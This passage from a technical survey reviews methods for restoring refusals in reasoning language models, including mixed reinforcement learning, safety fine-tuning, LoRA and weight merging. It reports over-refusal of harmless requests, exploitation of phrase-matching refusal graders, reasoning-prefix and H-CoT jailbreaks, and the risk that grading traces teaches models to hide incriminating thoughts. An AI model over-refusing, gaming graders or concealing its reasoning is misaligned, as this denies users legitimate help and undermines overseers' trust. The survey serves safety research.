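A harmful prompt gives no training signal when the model refuses it every time, because every answer earns the same reward of 1. Harmful prompts therefore affect training mainly when the model starts to comply with some of them. With 16 answers per prompt, as Peng and colleagues used, a model that complies 1 per cent of the time gives at least one harmful answer in about 15 per cent of groups, and one that complies 5 per cent of the time does so in 56 per cent. A single harmful answer among 15 refusals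 gets an advantage of −3.87, so it is strongly discouraged.

### Why the look-alikes are necessary

Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful requests look harmful to a model, and so do 20 per cent of the harmless look-alikes. The model can answer everything, refuse whatever looks harmful, or refuse every request that isn't a mathematics or coding problem. The table gives the average reward for each policy.

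| Policy | Harmful requests | Look-alikes | Equal numbers of both | Harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refuse what looks harmful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Refuse everything | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When training includes both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, the model earns the most reward by judging each request. Without the look-alikes, it earns the most by refusing them all, because it then also refuses the 10 per cent of harmful requests that it fails to recognise. Including mathematics problems doesn't prevent this, because they look so different from harmful requests that the model can keep solving them while refusing everything else.

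A few look-alikes are not enough. In this example, blanket refusal still earns the most reward if more than 89 per cent of the non-reasoning prompts are harmful, and answering everything earns the most if fewer than 18 per cent are. The look-alikes also have to be added early, because once a model refuses in all its sampled answers to the Python question, every reward in the group is 0, every advantage is 0, and training on the look-alikes can no longer teach it to help.

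### A mixed run that starts from flawed reasoning

Peng and colleagues used the mixture to train two students distilled from R1, a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 14 billion. Both had already been through reasoning SFT, so the aim was to repair their safety while continuing their training in mathematics. A guard model, a classifier for unsafe text, scored the replies to harmful requests. A small Llama model scored the replies to the look-alikes 0, 0.5 or 1 for helpfulness. The optimiser was DAPO, the GRPO variant without a KL penalty.

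They also tested an addition to the plain mixture, called RECAP, to address a weakness they found in reasoning models. The models tend to continue whatever reasoning they are given, and an attacker who can write the start of a trace can exploit this. When the researchers inserted the first 200 words of the smallest R1 student's reasoning into the traces of four larger students, the average share of safe replies to the StrongREJECT prompts fell from 58 to 37 per cent. Inserting reasoning from the safest student raised the average for the four less safe ones from 44 to 64 per cent.

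For half of the safety and over-refusal prompts, RECAP begins the reasoning trace with bad reasoning. If the request is harmful, the first 500 words come from a less safe model's plan to comply. If the request is harmless but looks harmful, they come from a model that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned to be too cautious. The model being trained continues from there and earns the reward only if its final answer is safe or helpful, as the prompt requires. The update applies only to the words the model wrote itself.

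| Model and training | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest | MATH500 | 2024 AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama student, before | 57.8% | 24.4% | 90.4% | 81.0% | 70.0% |
| SFT on the same prompts | 73.5% | 71.6% | 80.0% | 81.9% | 63.3% |
| Plain mixture | 96.8% | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen student, before | 68.7% | 34.4% | 96.0% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
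| SFT on the same prompts | 85.4% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Plain mixture | 99.0% | 77.6% | 96.8% | 88.8% | 86.7% |
| RECAP | 99.0% | 91.7% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 86.7% |

The plain mixture was enough to fix both models' responses to direct harmful requests. RECAP's main advantage is on jailbreaks, where it added 14 to 16 points, although the test prompts contained no inserted reasoning. The results are averages over three runs, which is better practice than most studies of this kind follow.

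The plain mixture lowered the Llama student's helpfulness on XSTest by 12 points, even though it included 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training on equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns to tell them apart.

Peng and colleagues' ablations, run without the mathematics problems, support their account of why RECAP works. When every harmful request began with flawed reasoning, safety was worse than when an intermediate share did. They attribute this to the model never practising how to begin safely on its own. Inserting safe reasoning also gave worse results than inserting none, presumably because the model could earn the reward by following it.

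RECAP also remained effective when an attacker wrote the whole reasoning trace and the model wrote only the answer. The Llama student then gave safe replies 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.3 per cent after training on the plain mixture. After three rounds in which the attacker inserted flawed reasoning and told the model to start again, the figures were 97.4 and 69.7 per cent.

### Scoring a safe reply

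A developer can detect refusals by matching stock phrases and reward them. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with three instruct models with 3 or 7 billion weights. Each model had to reason about the safety of a request before answering. It received one reward for following that format and another for refusing a harmful request, with an equal penalty for refusing a harmless one. A reward model added a bonus for better-than-average answers to harmless requests.

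Fewer than 200 training steps cut the ASR on the WildGuardTest jailbreaks from 31.6 to 6.4 per cent for the smaller Qwen model, from 14.0 to 2.4 for the Llama model and from 27.1 to 0.3 for the larger Qwen model. The share of harmless CoCoNot requests that the models answered rose by more than 2 points for the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model, but fell from 96.3 to 93.1 per cent for the larger Qwen model.

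Phrase matching takes little compute, but it can mistake ordinary answers for refusals and reward harmful ones. The phrase list includes "I am not" and "As an AI", so "I am not sure which version you have, but this script should work" can count as a refusal. A reply that opens with "I'm sorry" and then gives harmful instructions can earn the full reward. The prompt template limits the problem by telling the model to refuse with one fixed sentence. But the safety test applied the same matching before running Llama-Guard, so a model that learned to exploit the matching in training might also have passed the test.

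A guard model can evaluate the whole reply and output either a verdict or a score. Peng and colleagues tried both with the Llama student. The first row for each method comes from their main runs.

| Method | Safety reward | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | Score | 72.9% | 78.0% | 82.2% |
| Plain mixture | Verdict, 0 or 1 | 72.9% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
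| RECAP | Score | 88.8% | 91.9% | 83.6% |
| RECAP | Verdict, 0 or 1 | 82.2% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

They conclude that scores make models safer than verdicts do, which holds for RECAP. In the plain mixture, however, the score did not improve results on WildJailbreak and lowered helpfulness by 11 points. This may be because advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four refusals score 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, their advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, as large as in a group where half the answers were harmful. The model then learns to refuse more and more emphatically, even though all four replies were fine. With a verdict, all four would earn 1 and the group would have no effect on training. DAPO discards groups in which every reward is above a threshold, so the effect also depends on the developer's choice of threshold.

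A model can learn to exploit the errors of any learned grader. Peng and colleagues checked for this by using a different judge, GPT-4o, and by asking three people to label 250 replies. The people rated 92.8 per cent of RECAP's replies safe and 82.0 per cent of the plain mixture's, close to GPT-4o's figures of 93.6 and 82.4.

### Letting the grader read the reasoning

AlphaAlign and RECAP reward only the final answer, so the trace can contain anything that leads to a safe reply. Jia and colleagues graded the trace as well, using a general-purpose reward model and the prompts from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples. Their training included no mathematics and came after the models' reasoning training.

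Reinforcement learning made the models slightly safer than SFT on the same prompts. The refusal rate on AirBench rose from 0.26 to 0.66 for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, compared with 0.59 after SFT. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.40 to 0.58, compared with 0.51 after SFT. Over-refusal could account for part of the gain, but Jia and colleagues did not test for it. The comparison with SFT also can't show whether grading the trace helped.

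They looked for changes in the reasoning itself by measuring how uncertain the model was about the next token after words such as "wait" and "hmm". After reinforcement learning, the average uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0.09 bits for harmful requests but barely changed for AIME problems, from 3.12 to 3.00. The training seems to have made the model's reasoning about harmful requests more certain while leaving its exploration of mathematics mostly unchanged.

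Grading the trace for safety makes sense when users can read it, but may not make it safe, since many of R1's traces remained unsafe after DeepSeek applied its safety reward to the whole response. Grading the trace could also teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts while still acting on them, which would make traces less useful for oversight.

Another design rewards one part of the reasoning trace for exploring how the model might comply, and the last part of the response for staying safe. The aim is to reduce over-refusal, because working through what a harmful answer would involve can show that an ambiguous request is harmless. The training is unstable without rewards on the reasoning steps. It also produces harmful traces by design, which a developer would have to hide from users.

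### Trimming the part of an update that hurts reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, mix safety, reasoning and ordinary harmless prompts in every update and try to remove the conflict between them. They begin with supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests, which teaches the model to assess a request, explain what is wrong with it and offer a safe alternative. They then drop the prompts that the model already handles well and favour those of moderate difficulty. A language model grades each reply to a harmful request in four ways, and the safety reward is a weighted sum:

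$$R=R_{reasoning}+\alpha_1R_{harmless}+\alpha_2R_{consistent}+\alpha_3R_{useful}$$

The first part of the reward is for explicit safety reasoning in the trace. The other parts reward keeping harmful content out of both the trace and the answer, making the answer consistent with the trace, and offering the user a useful alternative. A second language model writes guidelines for each prompt in advance, such as a list of the harmful details to look for. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but unlike rewards from an answer checker, these depend on a learned judge.

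The new element is a correction to the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the weights. Let *g_s* be the gradient from the safety prompts and *g_r* the gradient from the reasoning problems. If their inner product is negative, the safety update lowers the reasoning reward. Sun and colleagues replace *g_s* with the closest direction that doesn't:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

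In a model with only two weights, *g_r* might be (1, 0) and *g_s* might be (−2, 3). Their inner product is −2, so the safety update would undo some of the progress in reasoning. The correction adds 2 × (1, 0) to *g_s* and gives (0, 3), which doesn't affect reasoning and keeps the rest of the safety update. If the first number in *g_s* had been positive, the formula would have left *g_s* unchanged.

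This formula rightly compares the joint update with an update on the reasoning problems alone. However, its guarantee holds only for very small steps, so real steps can still reduce accuracy somewhat. It also covers only the reasoning problems used to compute *g_r*. When the conflict is severe, the correction removes much of the safety update, so Sun and colleagues keep the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, which leaves out the problems whose accuracy most needs protection.

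They report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals than other methods, with no loss of general reasoning, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights, by far the widest range of sizes among these experiments. But results across model sizes don't show how the method holds up over a long reasoning run, which is what might weaken refusals. The method also gives reasoning priority over safety. A developer more worried about losing refusals could swap the roles of the two gradients and trim the reasoning update wherever it hurt safety.

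### Adding safety rewards after reasoning training

A developer can also finish reasoning training first and then reward safety in a separate stage. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI instead mixed other rewards into the final reinforcement learning stage of R1 and Olmo 3, but neither ran the same training without the other rewards.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with AlphaAlign's, trained three reasoning models in a separate safety stage, using 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts and no mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a safe reply to a harmful prompt or a safe, compliant reply to a harmless one.

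Like RECAP, their method trains the model to recover from bad reasoning, but it uses the model's own bad reasoning. During training, a guard model checks each token of the trace. When it flags two tokens in a row, the method cuts the trace at the first unsafe point and stores the beginning. Later attempts start from these stored beginnings, and the model earns the reward if it still reaches a safe answer. The store discards its oldest entries, so the model practises on mistakes it currently makes. Chen and colleagues also found that freshly sampled text helps, but because it limits forgetting.

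| Model | Measure | Before | Plain RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | Safe on WildJailbreak | 48.1% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| | Helpful on XSTest | 91.2% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| | 2024 AIME | 51.9% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8 billion | Safe on WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| | Helpful on XSTest | 96.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
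| | 2024 AIME | 44.4% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safe on WildJailbreak | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| | Helpful on XSTest | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| | 2024 AIME | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 62.3% |

RECAP performed much worse here than in its own paper. It gained 4 to 5 points over plain reinforcement learning on the distilled models and lost nearly 3 on Qwen3-8B, whereas Peng and colleagues had found a gain of 10 points on a smaller Qwen3 model. Teams often tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so neither comparison is conclusive. The two papers' scores also aren't directly comparable, since the untrained Llama student gave safe replies to 24.4 per cent of the WildJailbreak prompts in one and 48.8 per cent in the other.

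Self-ReSET also beat plain reinforcement learning on Fortress, a set of jailbreaks written by experts, by 13 to 16 points on all three models. It did poorly against H-CoT, an attack that hides a harmful aim in reasoning that looks benign. Only 23.5 per cent of the Qwen student's replies and 37 per cent of the Llama student's were safe, compared with 3 per cent and 1 per cent under plain reinforcement learning.

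### Does the mixture cost reasoning accuracy?

Most of these results show no loss of reasoning. The clearest exception is in the AlphaAlign experiments, where the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 8.3 points while the two Qwen models gained 4.4 and 2.9 points. All three started as ordinary instruct models, and none of their training runs included mathematics.

The other runs without mathematics did no such damage. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 46.3 to 49.5 per cent for the R1 student and from 74.2 to 75.2 for Qwen3-8B, although Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points on GPQA. Self-ReSET's AIME scores rose by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Safety prompts are unlikely to teach a model competition mathematics, so gains this small are probably noise, and a real loss of the same size could go unnoticed. Self-ReSET's AIME scores average 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, and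 chance can move that average by a few points.

The evidence from Peng and colleagues is harder to interpret because their AIME score counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in half its attempts will almost certainly pass, and one that solves it in a fifth of its attempts will pass 97 per cent of the time, so a large loss of reliability would barely lower the score. Their MATH500 and GSM8K scores, which allow one attempt, are more informative, and both rose.

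The second difficulty is the baseline. The mixture contained 3,000 mathematics problems, and training on those should raise the scores by itself. Peng and colleagues compared the result with the model before training and with other methods on the same 5,000 prompts. To measure how much the safety prompts reduced the gain, they would have needed the same run on the 3,000 problems alone. If that run had gained 5 points on MATH500 and the mixture gained 1, the safety prompts would have reduced the gain by 4 points.

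The runs were also short. One pass through 5,000 prompts with 16 answers each makes 80,000 answers, about a sixty-sixth of the number in R1-Zero's training, and only 48,000 of them were to mathematics problems. Many of those problems were easy, since the Llama student could already solve 90 per cent of GSM8K. A model learning much harder mathematics over thousands of steps may find it harder to learn refusals without its reasoning getting worse, or may be more likely to lose the refusals it has. We also don't know what share of harmful prompts such a run would need. A small share might be enough, since Yong and Bach needed only 50 safety examples during reasoning SFT.

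A fair test would start from an instruct model that reliably refuses harmful requests and train three copies with the same long run on hard mathematics and code. The first copy would see only the reasoning problems, the second would also see harmful requests and harmless look-alikes throughout, and the third would see those requests only in a short stage at the end. Comparing the first two would show how much safety the mixed training preserves and how much it reduces reasoning ability. The third would show whether a developer could leave out the safety prompts during the long run and restore safety afterwards. All three copies would need the same number of reasoning problems, because otherwise the safety prompts would also reduce practice on mathematics.

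## Safety fine-tuning after reasoning training, and its cost in reasoning

About ten minutes of supervised fine-tuning can restore the refusals a model lost during reasoning training, but it may also erase the gains from that training. Huang and colleagues reported this in March 2025 and coined the term "safety tax" for the reasoning loss. Later studies found losses from zero to about 40 percentage points, depending on which refusals the model learns to imitate and how training changes its weights.

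### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

Huang and colleagues downloaded and tested three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each: s1.1, the R1-distilled Qwen student, and LIMO. They did no reasoning training themselves, because the models' developers had already trained them with SFT on worked reasoning examples. The safety training was also SFT, applied to all the weights, with five passes through 1,000 harmful requests.

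They compared two sets of refusals. In the first, DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. The second comes from Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain dataset, where each trace discusses the request at length before declining. The harmful score is the share of answers to 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

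| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (Qwen 32B instruct) | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B as released | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After refusals with reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Fine-tuning on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left s1.1 less accurate than its parent on all three tests. Fine-tuning on the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points on average, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as its parent did. This smaller loss is less certain, because it amounts to three problems on the AIME, and a 7-point gap on GPQA's 198 questions could be chance. Some loss is still likely, since all three scores fell.

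Sun and colleagues, who proposed one of the mixed training methods, write the reasoning loss as

$$T=\max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\big)$$

where *J* is reasoning performance, *θ₀* the model before safety training and *θ* the model after it. For s1.1 with short refusals, *T* is 63.4 − 32.5, or 30.9 points. The formula counts any gain as zero, so noise alone produces a positive average. If the true change is zero and measured changes scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average tax comes out at about 2 points.

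For the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning only on GPQA.

| Model | GPQA as released | GPQA, short refusals | GPQA, reasoned refusals | Harmful score as released | Harmful score, short refusals | Harmful score, reasoned refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

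Training on short refusals lowered all three models' GPQA scores to the parent's 40.4 or below. After training on reasoned refusals, the R1 student answered only two fewer questions correctly, but it became little safer. LIMO lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the R1 student lost so little because a larger R1 student had written the SafeChain traces, which made their style familiar.

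One of their examples shows how lost ability can look like safety. They asked s1.1 for a vulgar Spanish word beginning with "f", and it found one after a long reasoning trace. After safety fine-tuning on SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but concluded that no such word existed.

### Why a fixed refusal can cost so much

Every example in DirectRefusal opens the reasoning trace with the same sentence, so five passes train a model on that opening 5,000 times. The dataset contains no harmless requests, so a model that writes this sentence for every prompt fits the data as well as one that checks for harm. If the model then opens its trace for a mathematics problem with this sentence, it may refuse or answer without any working.

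Some evidence suggests that part of the measured reasoning loss may be refusal of harmless problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, and its MATH500 score fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent. They found that the repaired models relied heavily on memorised refusal sentences, which they say explains why the models' MATH500 answers shared so few words with the originals.

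Unfamiliar wording also moves the weights further. For each word, the training signal on the correct choice is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. If a model gives each word of a trace in its own style a probability of 0.9 and each word of the fixed sentence 0.01, the signal per word is about ten times stronger for the fixed sentence (0.99 versus 0.1).

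Comparing different kinds of refusal on the same models helps show whether brevity or unfamiliarity harms reasoning. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) did this with SFT on four reasoning models. Each training set had 1,000 safe replies to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless requests with answers from R1. The table gives average accuracy on MATH500, the AIME and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The last column gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four models and three kinds of request, two of them jailbreaks.

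| Safety data | R1-distilled Qwen-7B | R1-distilled Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-distilled Qwen-32B | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 47.2% | 80.0% | 73.5% | 58.8% |
| R1's reasoning, with a prompt against wavering | 58.9% | 41.9% | 76.6% | 73.4% | 5.7% |
| Short reasoning from GPT-4o | 59.7% | 42.8% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 6.8% |
| Reasoning that fills in a template | 57.4% | 45.3% | 79.0% | 74.8% | 4.2% |
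| Fixed refusal with an empty trace | 58.4% | 44.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 31.5% |

Fine-tuning on short reasoning lowered reasoning scores by at most 4.4 points, even though GPT-4o wrote that reasoning and its style can't have matched the models' own. So neither short reasoning nor unfamiliar text is enough to cause a large loss. The large losses came from the one dataset in which every example had the same refusal and an empty reasoning trace.

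Even those losses don't look like a general decline in reasoning. Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9 to 25.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench but kept its AIME score of 80.8. The 32-billion-weight student fell from 92.2 to 52.2 per cent on MATH500, while its coding score rose slightly. These models may have learned to skip their reasoning only on some kinds of problem. Qwen3 is especially prone to this because it also answers with an empty trace when the user switches thinking off. The smallest student lost no accuracy, but its ASR stayed at 63.3 per cent.

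Fine-tuning on reasoned refusals can still leave a model easy to jailbreak. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe replies from R1, strong jailbreaks still succeeded 63.0 per cent of the time on average. In many of the traces, the model rejected the harmful request but reasoned indecisively about its harmless-looking framing, such as a persona the user had asked it to adopt. Generating the replies with a prompt that told R1 to refuse at once and not look for other ways to comply cut the success rate to 13.0 per cent. SafeChain's replies were also selected by a safety classifier, so the same indecision may explain why fine-tuning on them restores so little safety.

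### The opposite result from SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on their dataset preserved reasoning. They fine-tuned two models distilled from R1 on it, and also on a comparison set that pairs the same 40,000 requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which have no reasoning traces.

| Model | Safety data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval | Safe on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
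| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | None | 83.4% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 36.4% |
| | GPT-3.5 answers | 79.4% | 33.3% | 14.5% | 62.2% | 95.2% |
| | SafeChain | 83.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% | 63.4% | 53.4% |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | None | 86.6% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| | GPT-3.5 answers | 70.0% | 16.7% | 17.4% | 51.2% | 98.1% |
| | SafeChain | 83.2% | 43.3% | 40.5% | 54.9% | 62.3% |

Training on answers without traces cut the LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, while training on SafeChain left them unchanged. But some of the gains in this table can't come from better reasoning. The Qwen student's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, rose by 24 points after safety training. Sun and colleagues measured the same student at 89.6 per cent on that test before safety training. Jiang and colleagues always picked the most likely next token and, on the coding tests, penalised repetition.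 These settings probably lowered the starting scores, so safety training that changed the model's style could look like an improvement.

The conflict with Huang and colleagues is also narrower than it appears. They trained on a SafeChain sample of 1,000 examples, all harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues used the full dataset, in which 55 per cent of the requests are harmless, so their training still included ordinary answers. They also used a fifth of the learning rate, and their models had learned to reason from R1. On the one R1 student that Huang and colleagues tested, both studies found that SafeChain barely reduces reasoning ability and improves safety only modestly.

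### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

To test whether unfamiliar data cause the loss, Xie and colleagues had the model rewrite each safety trace in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. A filter restored the original text when a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data, with the same settings as for the original data.

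Before any safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 per cent accuracy over four tests. It gave safe replies to an average of 38.3 per cent of prompts over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
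| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting cut the reasoning loss on DirectRefusal from 39.3 points to 9.1. On s1.1-32B it cut the loss from 21.4 points to 8.3, but the model replied safely to 82.0 per cent of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 91.6 per cent with the original text. Rewriting helped little with STAR-1, whose traces already contain reasoning based on a written policy.

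Besides changing the style, a reasoning model asked to restate a one-line thought will probably make it longer and more varied, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that variety matters. An experiment could separate these effects from that of style by comparing the model's own rewrites with equally long and varied rewrites by a different model. The results of the on-policy self-distillation study do support using the model's own text.

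Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning declines as "distribution shift" increases, which they measure by how closely a repaired model's MATH500 answers resemble the original model's. This correlation is close to circular, since a model that stops solving a problem will also stop writing similar solutions. Their mixture experiment is better evidence. With 600 training examples, accuracy rose from 29.0 to 66.4 per cent as the rewritten share went from none to all.

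Their absolute scores need some caution because the parent model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored only 19.2 per cent on MATH500 in their test, while Cho and colleagues found more than 75 per cent for the same model. The scoring may depend heavily on the answer's format, which safety training can also change.

### Changing fewer weights

LoRA offers a way to keep the short refusals and still protect reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three R1 students of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights on DirectRefusal, once with all the weights and once with LoRA. The update that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix is

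$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *r*, the rank, is the number of columns in *B* and of rows in *A*, and *α* sets the scale. At rank 1, a matrix with 4,000 rows and 16,000 columns, or 64 million entries, changes through only 20,000 trainable numbers. The layer's output can then move in one direction only, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches one pattern. If mathematics problems rarely match that pattern, the update hardly touches them.

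Rank-1 LoRA was enough to make the models about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones on StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, and they kept most of their accuracy in mathematics, science and code. Accuracy dropped slightly for the 14-billion-parameter model on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model on the AIME, while the smallest model improved. Full fine-tuning changed most layers along many directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Updating only the middle 16 of 48 layers worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

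Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a linear model that first learns one task and then a second. Full training on the second task erases the first, because the new data contain faint noise in the old task's directions, and the best fit sets the weights there to zero. LoRA has too few directions to do this. If its rank exceeds what the new task needs by Δ, the loss on the old task is at most about

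$$C\,\frac{\Delta}{d}$$

where *C* is the loss from forgetting the old task completely and *d* is the number of directions that the old task effectively uses. With Δ at 1, the bound is 0.8 per cent of *C* when *d* is 118.5, and 83 per cent when *d* is 1.2. Reasoning should survive, on this account, because it uses many directions and refusal uses few.

Nobody has measured *d* for reasoning in a real model, so this remains an analogy. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which has no reasoning training, and found that it no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and following instructions. That fits the theory, but the model was also much smaller than the others and was evaluated on different tests.

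Xie and colleagues combined rewritten data with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights. Accuracy was 59.2 per cent, slightly above the 57.8 per cent before safety training, and 98.7 per cent of replies to harmful prompts were safe. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the safety scores reported for QLoRA on the original data are identical to those of the model before safety training on three sets of harmful prompts. Either that run had no effect or the reported scores are a mistake.

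### A general trade-off, or a bad recipe?

How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety fine-tuning depends on the training method, so the evidence doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of the loss as inevitable. Training all the weights on fixed refusals, with few or no harmless examples, usually causes a large loss. Training on varied refusals with some reasoning lowered the scores of the R1 students and Qwen3-14B by about 5 points or less, and LoRA brings the loss near zero even with fixed refusals. Rewarding safe replies during reinforcement learning also left mathematical ability mostly intact.

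The model's earlier training also matters. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned R1 students on STAR-1, and average accuracy over five tests fell from 45.9 to 43.5 per cent for the smallest, from 65.5 to 61.5 for the 7-billion-weight student and from 73.4 to 68.7 for the 14-billion-weight one. In Xie and colleagues' test, s1.1-7B lost 17 points after fine-tuning on the same dataset. This is probably because s1.1 learned to reason from 1,000 examples and the R1 students from about 800,000, so a thousand refusals could overwrite more of what s1.1 had learned. The two teams also used different tests, which may explain part of the gap.

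The loss in reasoning does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Zhang and colleagues found the largest losses in their two largest models, while Xie and colleagues found a larger loss in s1.1-7B than in s1.1-32B. Results can also differ widely for the same recipe. Two studies, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Xie and colleagues, trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal for five passes at the same learning rate, but the model's MATH500 score afterwards was 48.8 per cent in one and 74.4 per cent in the other.

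Safety fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which reasoning tests don't measure. Sun and colleagues found that after training on STAR-1, the 7-billion-weight R1 student wrongly refused 35.0 per cent of harmless prompts, up from 4.7 per cent, although it lost only 4 points of accuracy. Xie and colleagues found that training s1.1-7B on ten examples of harmful requests from DirectRefusal raised its average safety from 38.3 to 89.3 per cent, but reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 100 to 51.8 per cent. With ten harmful examples from R1-ACT it answered 43.8 per cent, and with the full set of 959, which includes harmless requests, it answered 81.2 per cent. Xue and Mirzasoleiman evaluated safety and reasoning but not over-refusal, so it isn't known whether rank-1 LoRA avoids the problem.

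Almost all of these models learned to reason by imitation. It is uncertain whether reasoning learned through large-scale reinforcement learning would be harder or easier to damage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the full R1 for safety with their own reinforcement learning method, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3 per cent. However, MMLU tests general knowledge more than long reasoning.

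## Restoring refusal by merging models and adding safety vectors

A developer can also try to restore refusals by combining a reasoning model's weights with those of related models, instead of training it further. Models derived from the same parent have matching sets of weights, so a developer can average two of them or add the difference between two of them to a third. This is meant to avoid the reasoning loss that safety fine-tuning can cause. In the most detailed test on reasoning models, a selective merge restored nearly all refusals but kept only about 40 to 70 per cent of the gain on competition mathematics. Most of the reasoning models in that test were trained by distillation rather than reinforcement learning.

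### Two kinds of weight arithmetic

Merging takes a weighted average of the two models, weight by weight:

$$\theta_{merged}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{reason}+\alpha\,\theta_{parent}$$

Here *α* is the parent's share. At 0 the result is the reasoning model, and at 1 it is the parent.

A safety vector is the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of an unsafe counterpart. The developer multiplies it by a scale *λ* and adds it to the reasoning model:

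$$\delta_{safe}=\theta_{safe}-\theta_{unsafe},\qquad \theta_{new}=\theta_{reason}+\lambda\,\delta_{safe}$$

Averaging is a special case of adding a safety vector, because the first formula equals *θ_reason* + *α*(*θ_parent* − *θ_reason*), with the reasoning model as the unsafe counterpart. This difference contains everything that reasoning training changed, so averaging reverses the useful changes along with the harmful ones. A well-made safety vector should contain mostly the changes that affect refusal.

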